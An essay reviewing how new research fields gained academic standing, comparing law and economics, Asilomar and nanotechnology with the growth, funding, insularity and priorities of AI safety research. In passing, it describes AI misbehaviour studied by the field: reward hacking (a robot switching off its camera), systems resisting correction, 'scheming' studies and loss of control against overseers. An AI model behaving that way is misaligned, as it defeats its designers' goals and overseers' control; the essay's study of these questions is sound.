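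Henry Manne, a law professor and persistent fundraiser, took the subject beyond Chicago. He first ran economics courses for law professors, and in 1976 started a two-week course for federal judges. To attract judges, the organisers paid for a beachside hotel, let them bring their families, and included Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson among the lecturers, according to *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024). From the second year the course had more applicants than places. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the future Supreme Court justice, wrote that the teaching was "far more intense than the Florida sun". She was among the 40 per cent of federal judges who had attended by 1990.

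Ash and colleagues also measured the course's effects by comparing judges' decisions before and after they attended with those of other judges on the same courts. After attending, judges used more economic language in their opinions, ruled against regulatory agencies more often, particularly on labour and the environment, and were more likely to send offenders to prison. Places went to whoever applied first, so the exact year in which a judge attended depended partly on luck. Ash and colleagues cannot completely rule out that some judges applied when their views were already changing, but this is still much stronger evidence of an effect than anything in the other histories. However, it is evidence of influence on the state, and does not show that the course improved the subject's standing in universities.

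The course was also less neutral than it looked. Prominent business and conservative foundations paid for much of it, which caused controversy even in the early years. Manne invited both liberal and conservative economists, but George Priest, who regularly taught on the course, observed that the liberals were given technical topics and that "a liberal economist teaching supply and demand is hardly dangerous". The course could shift rulings in a direction its funders liked without any lecturer telling a judge how to rule.

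Foundation money later helped law and economics enter elite law schools. The John M. Olin Foundation began funding programmes there in the early 1980s. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had them, other schools did not want to be left behind, and eight more followed between 1986 and 1989, including Stanford, Columbia and Berkeley. Muehlhauser reports that Olin and other conservative foundations spent at least $4.45 million on the field from 1985 to 1989. Of 33 economics students whom Olin fellowships supported through law school, 16 went on to academic posts.

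Law and economics therefore approached the state before it was fully established in the universities. When Manne invited the judges in 1976, the field had about thirty years of scholarship behind it, but few law schools had given it a permanent place. It did have a method that judges could learn in two weeks and apply to their own cases.

Other American conservatives of the time, with some of the same donors, tried to influence the law more directly and did worse. Their first public-interest law firms mostly reacted to liberal lawsuits and depended on local businessmen, who dropped their free-market principles whenever a regulation helped them. In 1980 a report by Michael Horowitz advised the donors to compete over ideas at universities and spend less on short-term activities such as court briefs. Many foundations followed this advice, and later efforts succeeded. The political scientist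 Steven Teles, whose history Muehlhauser relies on here, gives some of the credit to the donors' patience. But deregulation also suited the businesses that were paying, so an equally patient field without a rich constituency might achieve less. Muehlhauser makes a similar point about neoliberal economics.

### Asilomar

The molecular biologists who met at Asilomar were established scientists with a young technique. By the early 1970s, researchers could use recombinant DNA methods to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria. Nobody knew whether a modified bacterium might spread disease if it escaped. In 1974, eleven scientists led by Paul Berg, including James Watson, published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter in *Science*. They asked colleagues around the world to hold off on two types of experiment until someone had tried to evaluate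 the hazards. One type gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other used DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer.

The committee also asked for an international meeting, which took place from 24 to 27 February 1975. Most participants were biologists, with a few lawyers and some journalists. They agreed that most of the research could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk. These included physical precautions, such as safety cabinets and restricted access, and biological ones, such as weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. Participants thought that a few experiments, such as those with DNA from highly dangerous microbes, should not go ahead for the time being. In their *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975), the organisers acknowledged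 that the techniques had no practical application yet.

The American government largely adopted the scientists' scheme. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines that bound the laboratories it paid for. An encyclopedia article, *Asilomar Conference*, describes the meeting's containment rules as the model for those guidelines. Like the bioethicists, the scientists had offered officials workable rules when officials had few of their own, but the scientists were writing rules for themselves.

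The main criticism was that scientists had made these decisions alone. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that they were making public policy by imposing and then lifting the pause themselves. The participants had an interest in getting back to work, and they considered only laboratory safety, not biological weapons or the ethics of altering human genes. People who lived near the laboratories had no say. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held heated public hearings on a laboratory that Harvard planned and stopped some of the research for several months. A panel of local residents studied the question and then allowed the research to continue with extra safeguards. In the later debate over genetically modified crops, critics again complained that experts had defined the risks too narrowly.

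Asilomar is evidence against the idea that publicity should wait for results. Berg and his colleagues publicised a danger before they had evidence that it was real, and this does not seem to have hurt their standing with other biologists. They had several advantages over Drexler. Their technique already worked, many of them led the discipline they were asking to change, and they proposed restrictions on their own work as much as on anyone else's.

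### Does publicity before results harm a field?

Muehlhauser hypothesises that early publicity irritates scientists in neighbouring fields, especially when it comes with disparaging remarks. Those scientists then shut the newcomers out of the jobs, societies and grants they need to grow. He is "very uncertain" whether this had much effect on cryonics or molecular nanotechnology, and says doubts about feasibility might entirely explain their slow growth. Nobody had revived a frozen person or built an assembler, so cryobiologists and chemists might have rejected the same claims from a much quieter group, and young scientists might have stayed away anyway.

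Both failed fields combined early publicity, rude remarks and claims that nobody could demonstrate, so these cases cannot show how much each contributed to the failures. It would help to know what happened to a feasible technology whose advocates sought publicity early, and to an infeasible one whose advocates kept quiet. The second kind is especially hard to find, because a small group that worked on an impossible idea and never spoke to a journalist would leave few records. The failures we know about are therefore likely to be the ones that got publicity.

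Muehlhauser also chose his cases without systematic sampling, picking fields that resembled research on the risks of advanced AI as it stood in mid-2016 and for which he could find good histories. He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly and the others more quickly. For cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, he relied partly on the fields' own advocates, who would naturally tend to blame hostility from neighbouring fields rather than flaws in their own ideas.

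Exclusion by scientists may also have caused some of the publicity. People whom scientists have turned away still need money and recruits, and the general public is one of the few places left to look. In Drexler's case, publicity could be both a cause and a result of exclusion, since his 1981 paper appeared in a respectable journal five years before his popular book.

The fields that succeeded did not follow the proposed rule very closely. Bioethicists made television programmes and annoyed doctors, and Manne was teaching judges a decade before most elite law schools had a programme in law and economics. Publicity also seems to have helped lab-grown meat, though its researchers had a product to show, a hamburger that people could eat.

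Even rudeness did not always do harm. Baird remembered that Richard Posner, one of the founders of law and economics, would spend six weeks on family law and then write articles arguing that everything said about it was "100 percent wrong". The specialists replied that they were only 80 percent wrong. They were probably no happier about this than the chemists were about Drexler, but they could check Posner's argument and publish an answer, and the quarrel gave both sides something to write about. Smalley could check Drexler's calculations too, but the two men disagreed about whether calculations were enough, and no experiment at the time could settle the question.

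## How did AI safety research gain academic standing?

AI safety research began much like molecular nanotechnology. Its early advocates mostly worked outside the discipline they were warning about, and the technology that worried them did not exist. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 and wrote largely for an online audience. According to Transformer, many prominent researchers say his writings, including a long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction, helped bring them into the field. Most academics were unimpressed. Naomi Saphra, a Harvard researcher who studies the inner workings of AI models, likened their suspicion to what people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Unlike Drexler, AI safety researchers eventually found experiments that sceptics could run themselves.

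### The first academic allies

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, gave the worry a more scholarly form. In a 2003 paper he imagined a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Even without hating people, the machine uses up everything within reach, including them, because its goal gives it no reason to stop. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) developed such arguments. In *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, the hosts say the book greatly influenced Elon Musk and others in technology. Their guest Shazeda Ahmed, who led the 2024 study of the field's epistemic culture, says it is among the books newcomers read.

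The book did less to persuade people who built AI systems. In *Transcript*, an interview for the non-profit Future of Life Institute two years later, Conn (2016) described watching four White House symposia on AI. Researchers there often insisted on discussing only short-term issues. Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, had compared worrying about long-term AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. But when the symposium researchers described their own work, they kept raising control, transparency and bias, which would also matter for more advanced systems.

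In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a meeting in Puerto Rico that brought together people such as Bostrom and some AI researchers who had already shown interest. An open letter from the meeting called for research on how to gain AI's benefits "while avoiding the potential pitfalls". Many researchers signed, perhaps because it didn't commit them to Bostrom's conclusions. Musk then gave $10 million for research grants. The meeting and the donation gave the field a network of researchers and money from a source that would accept failure, both of which Snodin and Kinniment found in most successful fields.

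In 2016 Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley. He was the kind of high-status dissenter that Frickel and Gross consider important. Nobody could plausibly say he didn't understand AI, and he could supervise doctoral students.

### Turning distant worries into experiments

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, also published in 2016, did more than any other paper to connect these worries with ordinary AI research. Amodei, Olah and their colleagues wrote it at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Dario Amodei told Conn that he found Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought-provoking, but wanted for now to stick to the kinds of systems people were actually building. He had also found that machine-learning researchers had already written a fair amount about failures, in literatures that had little to do with one another.

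Amodei and colleagues focused on accidents, in which a system causes harm that its designer did not expect. They sorted accidents by where the design process goes wrong, and used an imaginary cleaning robot as their example. First, the designer may specify the wrong objective. A robot rewarded only for moving a box may knock over a vase (a negative side effect), and one rewarded for seeing no mess may switch off its camera (reward hacking). Second, the right objective may be impractical to check in every case. The robot can't ask its owner about every object before throwing it away, so it has to generalise from a few answers (scalable oversight). Third, the system may do damage because it hasn't learned enough. It may experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration), or use habits it learned in an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous (distributional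 shift).

The older worries are still recognisable here. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* connects side effects with Bostrom's paperclip machine, and scalable oversight with the problem of supervising a superintelligence. But a student could now work on side effects or scalable oversight with a small simulation.

Side effects show how the restatement worked. An obvious remedy is to penalise the robot for changing its surroundings, so that it loses more reward the larger the distance d(sᵢ, s₀) between the room's current state, sᵢ, and its starting state, s₀. Amodei and colleagues point out that the robot would then also resist changes made by other people or by nature. It would be better to compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but suddenly doing nothing can be dangerous if the robot is carrying a heavy box. They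 also considered penalising the robot's power to influence its surroundings, measured in bits of information. By that measure, a button that cuts off electricity to a million homes counts as only one bit, because the robot can either press it or not. None of these remedies quite worked, but readers could see why and try to improve on them.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also proposed experiments. It suggested a set of small simulated worlds with different kinds of trap for studying safe exploration, and, for distributional shift, a speech recogniser that could detect when its transcriptions of noisy or accented speech were likely to be wrong. In 2017 researchers at DeepMind released a collection of simple grid worlds for testing safety problems, and two recent learning agents failed to solve them satisfactorily.

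Ng's remark about Mars was a value challenge in Deephouse's sense, because it implied that there was nothing yet to study. Amodei and colleagues replied that one "need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to study accidents, so a sceptic could now accept the problems and reject the predictions. In Google's announcement of the paper, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative", which was a polite form of boundary work. Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that MIRI had studied some of the same issues, but "at a more philosophical level". Their paper was also an example of emulation, because it made safety research look much like other machine learning research.

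But the restatement didn't settle the original dispute. A simulated robot that breaks a vase shows that designers can specify goals badly, but not that a much more capable system would resist correction or kill anyone. Someone who doubted such dangers in 2015 could have worked on all five problems without changing their mind.

### What the five problems left out

Real accidents often have causes that are not on the list. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compared three of the five problems with past failures of AI systems. In one case, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Its software had not recognised a pedestrian outside a crossing, and the operator was looking at a phone. The causes went beyond the software and the operator. Uber's managers could review how operators behaved but rarely did so, and American accident investigators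 blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

Raji and Dobbe's medical example is IBM's Watson. A cancer centre in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a version meant to advise on treatment. Privacy laws blocked access to patient records, so the system relied on official guidelines and published studies, and its advice was often too general to help. The programme closed before any doctor was confident enough to use it on patients. A better training method would not have given IBM the records, though Amodei and colleagues might have called this a problem of scalable oversight. Raji and Dobbe also describe harm that occurs before anyone uses a system, such as harm to badly paid workers who label disturbing images.

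Part of this criticism is about scope, because Amodei and colleagues had explicitly left privacy, fairness and economic effects to other researchers. But the Uber crash was an accident by their own definition, and under their categories the fault lies in the design of a learning system rather than in the company that runs it. Raji and Dobbe picked their cases to make this point, so the cases can't show how often management is the main cause of accidents.

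In January 2017, the Future of Life Institute gathered AI researchers and others at Asilomar, the conference centre where the molecular biologists had met in 1975. The participants agreed on the 23 Asilomar AI principles, which cover subjects including privacy, research funding and superintelligence. Many senior AI researchers endorsed them, which made it harder to dismiss long-term safety as a concern of outsiders. The principles were not binding, however, unlike the biologists' rules, which became a condition of federal grants in 1976.

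### Training programmes and company teams

New researchers also needed somewhere to train. MATS, the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, pairs people early in their careers with experienced mentors. Transformer reports that applications have risen about twentyfold in three years and that the programme is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. The AI safety community has few departments of its own, so such programmes provide some of the guidance that a doctoral supervisor would. But they can't award doctorates or professorships, and their popularity with students is weak evidence of what appointment committees think.

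Companies offered computing power, research time and more prestige than universities could. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that he had been "relatively well-insulated" from its commercial side. Around 2022 the leading companies began to restrict what their staff could publish. A former OpenAI employee said that policy, legal and communications staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided projects they thought they would not be allowed to publish. Another former researcher there said that claims about how good AI would be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its dangers. Working on company teams gave safety researchers access to the best models but made them somewhat less independent.

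The size of the field depends heavily on who is counted. In September 2025, one analyst estimated that it had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers, compared with 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research, at some 70 organisations, and about 500 did other work such as policy, at 45. The analyst estimated the numbers from the organisations' websites, and several readers objected to the results. A member of Russell's centre, which was listed with 10 people, put the true figure at about 18 and said that many Chinese groups were missing. But a member of a Cambridge centre listed with 25 thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.

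Publication records give a much larger number. *Mind the Gap* used keywords and a language model to pick out papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. It found 2,874 papers purely on safety. The people who wrote them included 9,634 with no ethics papers, of whom only 1,233 had more than one paper in the collection. The field seems to consist of a fairly small core and a much larger number of people who contribute once. Some of them may work on the reliability of AI systems and not think of themselves as safety researchers.

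Nearly 3,000 papers at conferences of this kind are good evidence of academic acceptance, since reviewers from the rest of machine learning could have rejected them. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in academia. But AI safety seems to have gained most of this standing as a topic within computer science, not as a separate field. The professors who work on it generally hold posts in computer science, and computer scientists decide whether they get tenure. One would expect this from Hambrick and Chen's model, since the community emulated its neighbours so early.

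*Concrete Problems* only partly explains the change. Ahmed told Overthink that many sceptics became worried after the public tried ChatGPT. As AI systems became more capable, sceptics could see for themselves some of what the early advocates had warned about, which may have mattered more than better arguments.

### A close community with few funders

Ahmed and her colleagues asked how the people who hold these ideas keep their community going. They call it an "epistemic community", one with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. It has links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and to longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future.

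The forums, forecasts, research and prizes in the study reinforce one another. In its opening illustration, a computer science student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums and chooses a career in AI safety. The student later builds language models at a technology company by day and reads forum papers on making them safer in the evening. Forecasts of when AI will match human ability make the work feel urgent, and prizes pay people to work on questions that the community has chosen. In *Overthink*, Ahmed said that members post research on web forums without peer review and quickly build on one another's posts. An error that everybody in the community is inclined to believe could spread quickly this way.

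Ahmed and colleagues began the work in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving large sums to the community through his FTX Future Fund. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Ahmed recalled that some computer science professors used such money to buy out a semester of teaching and treated it like any other grant, without looking into the aims behind it.

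The fund closed when Bankman-Fried's company went bankrupt, which severely tested how much the community relied on its donors. The community survived, and Ahmed told Hendrix that by 2024 it was bigger than ever. But it still had another large donor, Coefficient Giving, which by its own count had spent nearly half a billion dollars on AI and related risks over about eight years, excluding its more recent grants. Less than 5 per cent of that went to student groups and courses. The total also excludes what companies spend on their own safety teams.

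Dependence on a few donors can discourage criticism even if the donors never ask for anything. Two researchers who criticised the methods of existential-risk research in a 2021 paper wrote that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. People around them had argued about whether funders would stop supporting them and their institutions. Coefficient Giving has said that it turns down the vast majority of the funding opportunities it considers and that a refusal doesn't reveal the reason. This is a fair point, but it doesn't help an applicant who has no other funder to approach.

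Personal ties add to these worries. METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of advanced models, grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded. Christiano used to work at OpenAI, became head of safety at the American government's AI testing centre and is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Transformer's sources thought that people generally handled such conflicts in good faith, but outsiders can't easily check this.

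The money may soon come from more people, though their interests may be no more varied. *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting*, which announces prizes for essays on how to spend the new money, anticipates an unprecedented amount from sales of Anthropic and OpenAI shares and from OpenAI's foundation. Safety research would then depend less on one foundation and more on people who got rich from the companies it is supposed to check.

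### Is AI safety unusually insular?

Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study neighbouring communities in depth, so their work can't show whether AI safety is more closed than others. *Mind the Gap* compares AI safety with AI ethics, which concentrates on present harms such as biased decisions. Both groups collaborated mostly among themselves. Among authors with at least two papers, collaborations within the group made up 73.5 per cent of the total for safety researchers and 68.2 per cent for ethics researchers.

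Across the safety and ethics groups, 83 per cent of collaborations were within a single group, and just 5 per cent of papers provided more than 85 per cent of the connections between the two. The groups may be less separate than the 83 per cent figure suggests, because 51 per cent of authors with two or more papers had published on both safety and ethics. *Studying People to Study AI* offers one reason for the distance. Technical researchers were more likely than others to undervalue interviews, surveys and similar methods, and they worked across disciplines less often.

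Some critics trace the field's problems to its origins. *Whose Safety?* (2026) describes a "dynamic, yet insular" community that developed mainly outside universities, and follows Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres in connecting that community's ideas to the eugenics tradition. It also objects that AI companies designed their frameworks for managing catastrophic risk internally, without public deliberation. That objection holds whatever the field's origins. The argument from origins is weaker against the research itself, because a field's history can help explain why people chose a question but can't show that their answer is wrong.

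Researchers who know the technical work have more specific complaints. Some specialists in language processing say that newcomers who study the insides of models don't engage with mainstream conferences and reinvent existing methods. Other researchers compare studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with the ape language research of fifty years ago. They worry that a small group of authors who already expect rogue AI may read too much into a model's behaviour. They want better evidence because they take the risk seriously themselves.

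The critics have also had trouble with mainstream publishing. Ahmed's study appeared in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (2024), a special issue of the online journal First Monday. The issue's editors told Hendrix that several of the papers had been hard to publish, partly because earlier reviewers disliked criticism of the computing community. The contributors therefore reviewed one another's work. AI safety researchers had given similar reasons for relying on their own forums.

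### Why researchers built their own institutions

Defenders say those institutions had little choice. For roughly a decade, very few academics would work on the subject, and federal agencies had little interest in funding it. Universities could not afford to train the largest models. A close network was also efficient when there were so few people to hire. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently vetted applicants for a new team, told Transformer that it was "just so much easier" to take someone he already knew.

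They also argue that peer review is a poor safeguard in computer science. Reviewing is difficult and unpaid, and some overworked reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT. Even the fastest conferences take about three months, which Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, compares to three years in other fields. Machine-learning researchers now generally put their papers online before review, so safety researchers who do the same are following normal practice in the discipline they were accused of ignoring.

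Exclusion better explains how the separate institutions began than why they remain. In 2023 the AI professor David Krueger listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing at conferences. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write a machine-learning paper, and were too busy, but none mentioned being rejected.

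The community has its own kind of review. To join the AI Alignment Forum, a selective discussion site, a researcher must win the trust of existing members, usually by posting good work on LessWrong, a larger forum. Working on alignment professionally is not enough. Academics in established fields also judge one another, but universities accept their judgement. Good standing on LessWrong can even count against a researcher elsewhere. Krueger warned that some claims common on the site lead established academics to think its users are very confident and know very little.

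### Proposals for stricter checking

In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found no independent check of any of them. Navaie proposes a code of eight principles. Researchers would register their hypotheses in advance, release their code and data unless these were dangerous or confidential, and report failed experiments as well as successful ones. They would also have to disclose their funders and any conflicts of interest. For every major safety claim, at least one independent team would try to break the result. Critics' reports would appear beside the original paper, and authors would keep an up-to-date list of what they did not know.

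The pilot also found that worst-case testing was limited to certain topics. All four papers on robustness or on deliberate attacks against models tested for the worst case, but none of the six papers on training from human feedback or on the internal workings of models did.

To make the code usable, Navaie gives a paper 0, 1 or 2 points on each principle. In a trial on eight alignment papers, agreement between raters was 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. People can therefore apply the scale fairly consistently. The trial doesn't show that papers with high scores are more likely to be right. Testing that would require following their claims for some years. A larger study is under way, with two people coding each of at least 30 papers.

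The code would let outsiders inspect the evidence behind a claim, which would address part of the complaint about insularity, though Navaie does not claim that it could certify an AI system as safe. Disclosure would do less to reduce dependence on a few funders, because readers would learn who had paid for the research but researchers would have no more donors.

Time pressure is likely to be the main obstacle. Researchers who think three months is too long to wait for a conference will not want to wait for a hostile replication too, and if only one laboratory adopted the code, it would fall behind its rivals. Navaie treats this as a coordination problem that journals, funders and laboratories would have to solve together. Coefficient Giving could probably move faster than any journal by making independent checks a condition of its grants, but that would give one foundation even more influence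 over the field.

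## How does AI safety research decide what to work on?

A foundation that pays for much of a field has a large say in what the field studies, and those priorities affect which dangers officials hear about first and who takes the field seriously. Suppose a researcher shows that a hiring system marks down applicants from poor neighbourhoods. If AI safety includes this problem, she can apply for the field's grants, speak at its conferences and advise governments as one of its experts. If it doesn't, she may see the field as a rival for money and attention.

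### Any harm, or mainly catastrophe?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini want to define AI safety broadly, to include any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Their definition covers biased decisions, loss of privacy and economic harm as well as large-scale terrorism and AI that escapes human control. They think many safety researchers would agree with this definition if asked, but talk and act as though the field were mainly about future catastrophes. For example, a 2021 agenda by researchers at Berkeley, Google and OpenAI emphasized "long-term and long-tail risks". A 2024 paper, whose authors included several prominent AI researchers, described the AI safety problem as a threat to human survival or human control.

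Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which meaning of "AI safety" would be most useful, rather than what people mean by it now. They think a good definition should explain why the field's typical projects belong together and should help reduce harm. Most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and its methods don't depend on how large the harm is. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb instructions because it learned from text containing both. Under the narrow definition, two teams could run the same experiments, but only the team that connected its results to future superintelligent systems would be doing safety research, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini regard as gatekeeping.

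They argue that research on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority in a broader field. A field that judged every project on its merits would still put this research first if it prevented more harm than other research, though they suspect that it would not.

This reply assumes that somebody can compare the merits. A committee can count the applicants whom a biased system rejected, but it has no record of past extinctions from which to estimate a probability, so it may favour the harm it can count. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also compare the narrow field with an idealised broad one, in which funders choose work on merit alone. Real funders are less impartial, and a group that specialises in a neglected danger may do more good than one that tries to weigh every danger fairly. Nobody expects a cancer institute to justify ignoring malaria, but people would if it called itself the institute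 of medicine. Critics have roughly this objection to a field that calls itself "AI safety" and studies mainly catastrophes.

The line between social harms and catastrophes may not be very sharp. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, which collects experts' judgements over several rounds. The experts gave each of 24 risks more than a 5 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm. Even if people took pragmatic precautions, the experts put five risks above 10 per cent, including weapons, cyberattacks, environmental harm and "inequality & unemployment". On these figures, someone who cared only about catastrophes would still have a reason to fund research on inequality.

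But the figures are suspiciously high. If the 24 risks were independent and each had a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 71 per cent over the five years that MIT Sloan says the study covers. The risks are surely not independent, which would lower the total, but the experts may still have understood catastrophe fairly loosely or found it hard to give any risk a very low probability.

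### What the published research covers

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, tried to settle part of this dispute by looking at what safety researchers publish. They searched Web of Science and Scopus, two large indexes of mostly peer-reviewed work, for papers whose title, abstract or keywords contained a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term connected with a stage of a system's life, such as design or deployment. They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers.

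Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh then read the papers and dropped any that did not give the need for safe AI as a motivation, or that applied only to one narrow use. They sorted the remaining 383 into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, for example a classifier that performs badly because some of its training examples are mislabelled. The next largest dealt with a lack of monitoring, which includes the difficulty of seeing why a system made a decision. The smallest group, on "undesirable behaviour", included the work closest to Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's worries, such as whether an agent would let people correct it and what happens if it can rewrite its own code.

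Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety extends the older engineering tradition that made aircraft and medicines safer, and that the field should welcome people with many different motives. Their review shows that a good deal of safety research has no particular connection to extinction, but it is much weaker evidence of how large a share of the field this is. In statistics, a "robust" method copes with noise and outliers, so a search for that word was bound to find many papers about them. The review also left out web forums and most preprints, where many of the people most worried about catastrophe publish. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge this gap, and also that they ran their search on 1 November 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT came out.

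The review also supports a different kind of breadth from the one Harding and Kirk-Giannini want. It had no search terms for bias, privacy or unemployment, so it mostly found engineering research. A field with this breadth could include everyone who works on noisy data and still exclude researchers who study hiring.

### Would a broader definition win allies?

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh see three drawbacks in tying AI safety to existential risk. It may exclude researchers who come to safety for other reasons, give the public the impression that the field studies nothing else, and make people who doubt the predictions resist safety measures in general. These are reasonable guesses about how people react, but a review of papers can't test them. (Whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms is a question for experiments on public opinion.)

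The evidence on allies is indirect. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" attracted machine-learning researchers but left out fairness and privacy, so it offers little evidence on whether a broader field would attract people who study those topics. Some of them might not want to join. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that much research on power, legitimacy and justice is not about reducing harm, and so falls outside even their definition. Someone who asks whether a company should have the right to make a decision at all may not want that question treated as one about safety.

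The opposite worry is that broadening the field will make it less clear which dangers the research is meant to prevent. One reader of Transformer, responding to a call for a wider movement, objected that loss of control is not an extension of job losses or concentrated power, because it involves an AI acting against its overseers. The remedies also differ, since retraining workers would not stop such a system.

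A coalition can also keep its members together by leaving things out. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), an essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, describes a joint submission by about ten organisations to an international consultation. Most of them had signed a public call for "red lines" that AI must not cross. Their submission named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks, because they feared that officials who disagreed about one risk would dismiss the whole letter. CeSIA declined to sign and sent its own. The omission reflected caution about the audience more than a broad definition of safety, which would have let them list a dozen risks.

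The essay also counted words in 1,534 written submissions to the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI governance. "Cyber" appeared in 518, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. Exact word counts are a crude measure, and a reader later estimated, with the author's agreement, that about 7 per cent of submissions raised loss of control in some form. Still, diplomats who read these submissions would not have guessed that many researchers consider loss of control the most serious risk.

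A broad definition of AI safety therefore seems fairly low-risk if researchers keep naming specific dangers, and it probably helps bring in engineers. Nobody has shown that it would also bring in the field's critics from AI ethics.

### Funders, companies and expert surveys

Most researchers need to work on something that somebody will pay for, so they don't wait for philosophers to settle the definition. Government funders sometimes ask outside experts what to fund. In April 2026, a cybersecurity forum held a two-day meeting on research priorities at the National Science Foundation's request (National Academies, *Securing AI Systems*, 2026). The meeting covered how to measure the security of AI systems and how well existing cybersecurity tools would work on them. Scientists who want the foundation's money now have a reason to describe their safety projects as security projects.

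Government audiences also have their own views about which threats are urgent. *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, surveyed people who work in American national security. Misuse by adversaries ranked first, with 72 per cent placing it among their top three threats, and automated disinformation ranked second. Researchers who study misuse are likely to interest this audience more easily than researchers who study an AI with goals of its own.

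Expert surveys are an attempt to choose more systematically. For its *Expert Survey*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, asked 53 specialists to rate 105 areas of technical research on importance and tractability, meaning how feasible progress would be. Many of the most promising areas concerned early warning and monitoring. These included tests of whether models can deceive people or help with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, research on how abilities emerge as models grow, and better oversight of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human help.

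Each specialist rated only some of the 105 areas, so a few unusual opinions could move an area a long way up or down the list, and small differences in rank probably mean little. The choice of label also matters. IAPS calls the subject "reliability and security" on its website, whereas the abstract of *Expert Survey* for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, uses "safety and security". Whatever the reason for the difference, people who dislike talk of extinction can easily accept the word "reliability".

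Rankings also depend on the criterion used. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, an agenda on a security company's website, ranks priorities once by importance and once by cost-effectiveness, and the lists differ. The most cost-effective priorities were basics such as shared resources, common ways of assessing systems and procedures for responding to incidents. The most important tended to require joint action by governments and leading companies, or difficult technical research. A small foundation and a government could both sensibly follow this agenda and fund quite different work.

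AI safety experts have disagreed about priorities for some time. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 of them between March 2023 and February 2024 and found them more divided than an outsider might expect. Seven accepted, to some degree, the standard story in which an AI with the wrong goals takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. The interviewees were most enthusiastic about research on what happens inside models, on testing models from the outside, and on governance.

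The people McLean interviewed also disagreed about what the field had done wrong. Some said it had ignored policy for too long, while others criticised it for calling for an unhelpful pause in AI development. There were also complaints about theoretical arguments, insularity and support for the leading companies. McLean counted only the people who happened to raise each point, so his numbers don't show what proportion were for or against it. The full range of opinion was probably wider, because everyone he interviewed accepted to some extent that AI was an existential risk, and nobody was available from MIRI, which several people criticised.

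### The Singapore meetings

Singapore's government has tried to find out what researchers can agree on despite all this. On 26 April 2025 it brought together more than 100 people from 11 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Chinese and Western academics, and officials from several governments. The meeting led to *The Singapore Consensus* (2025). A committee of eight academics, including Bengio and Russell, wrote a draft that combined the International AI Safety Report with existing agendas from companies, government bodies and universities, and the participants then commented on it over several rounds.

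The 2025 document sorts technical research into three areas. Risk assessment measures how likely and how severe a harm is. Development covers specifying what a system should do, building it and checking that it meets the specification. Control means watching a system once it is in use and intervening when necessary. Research on how society could withstand AI-related disruption appears only as a subsection of control, and policy research is left out.

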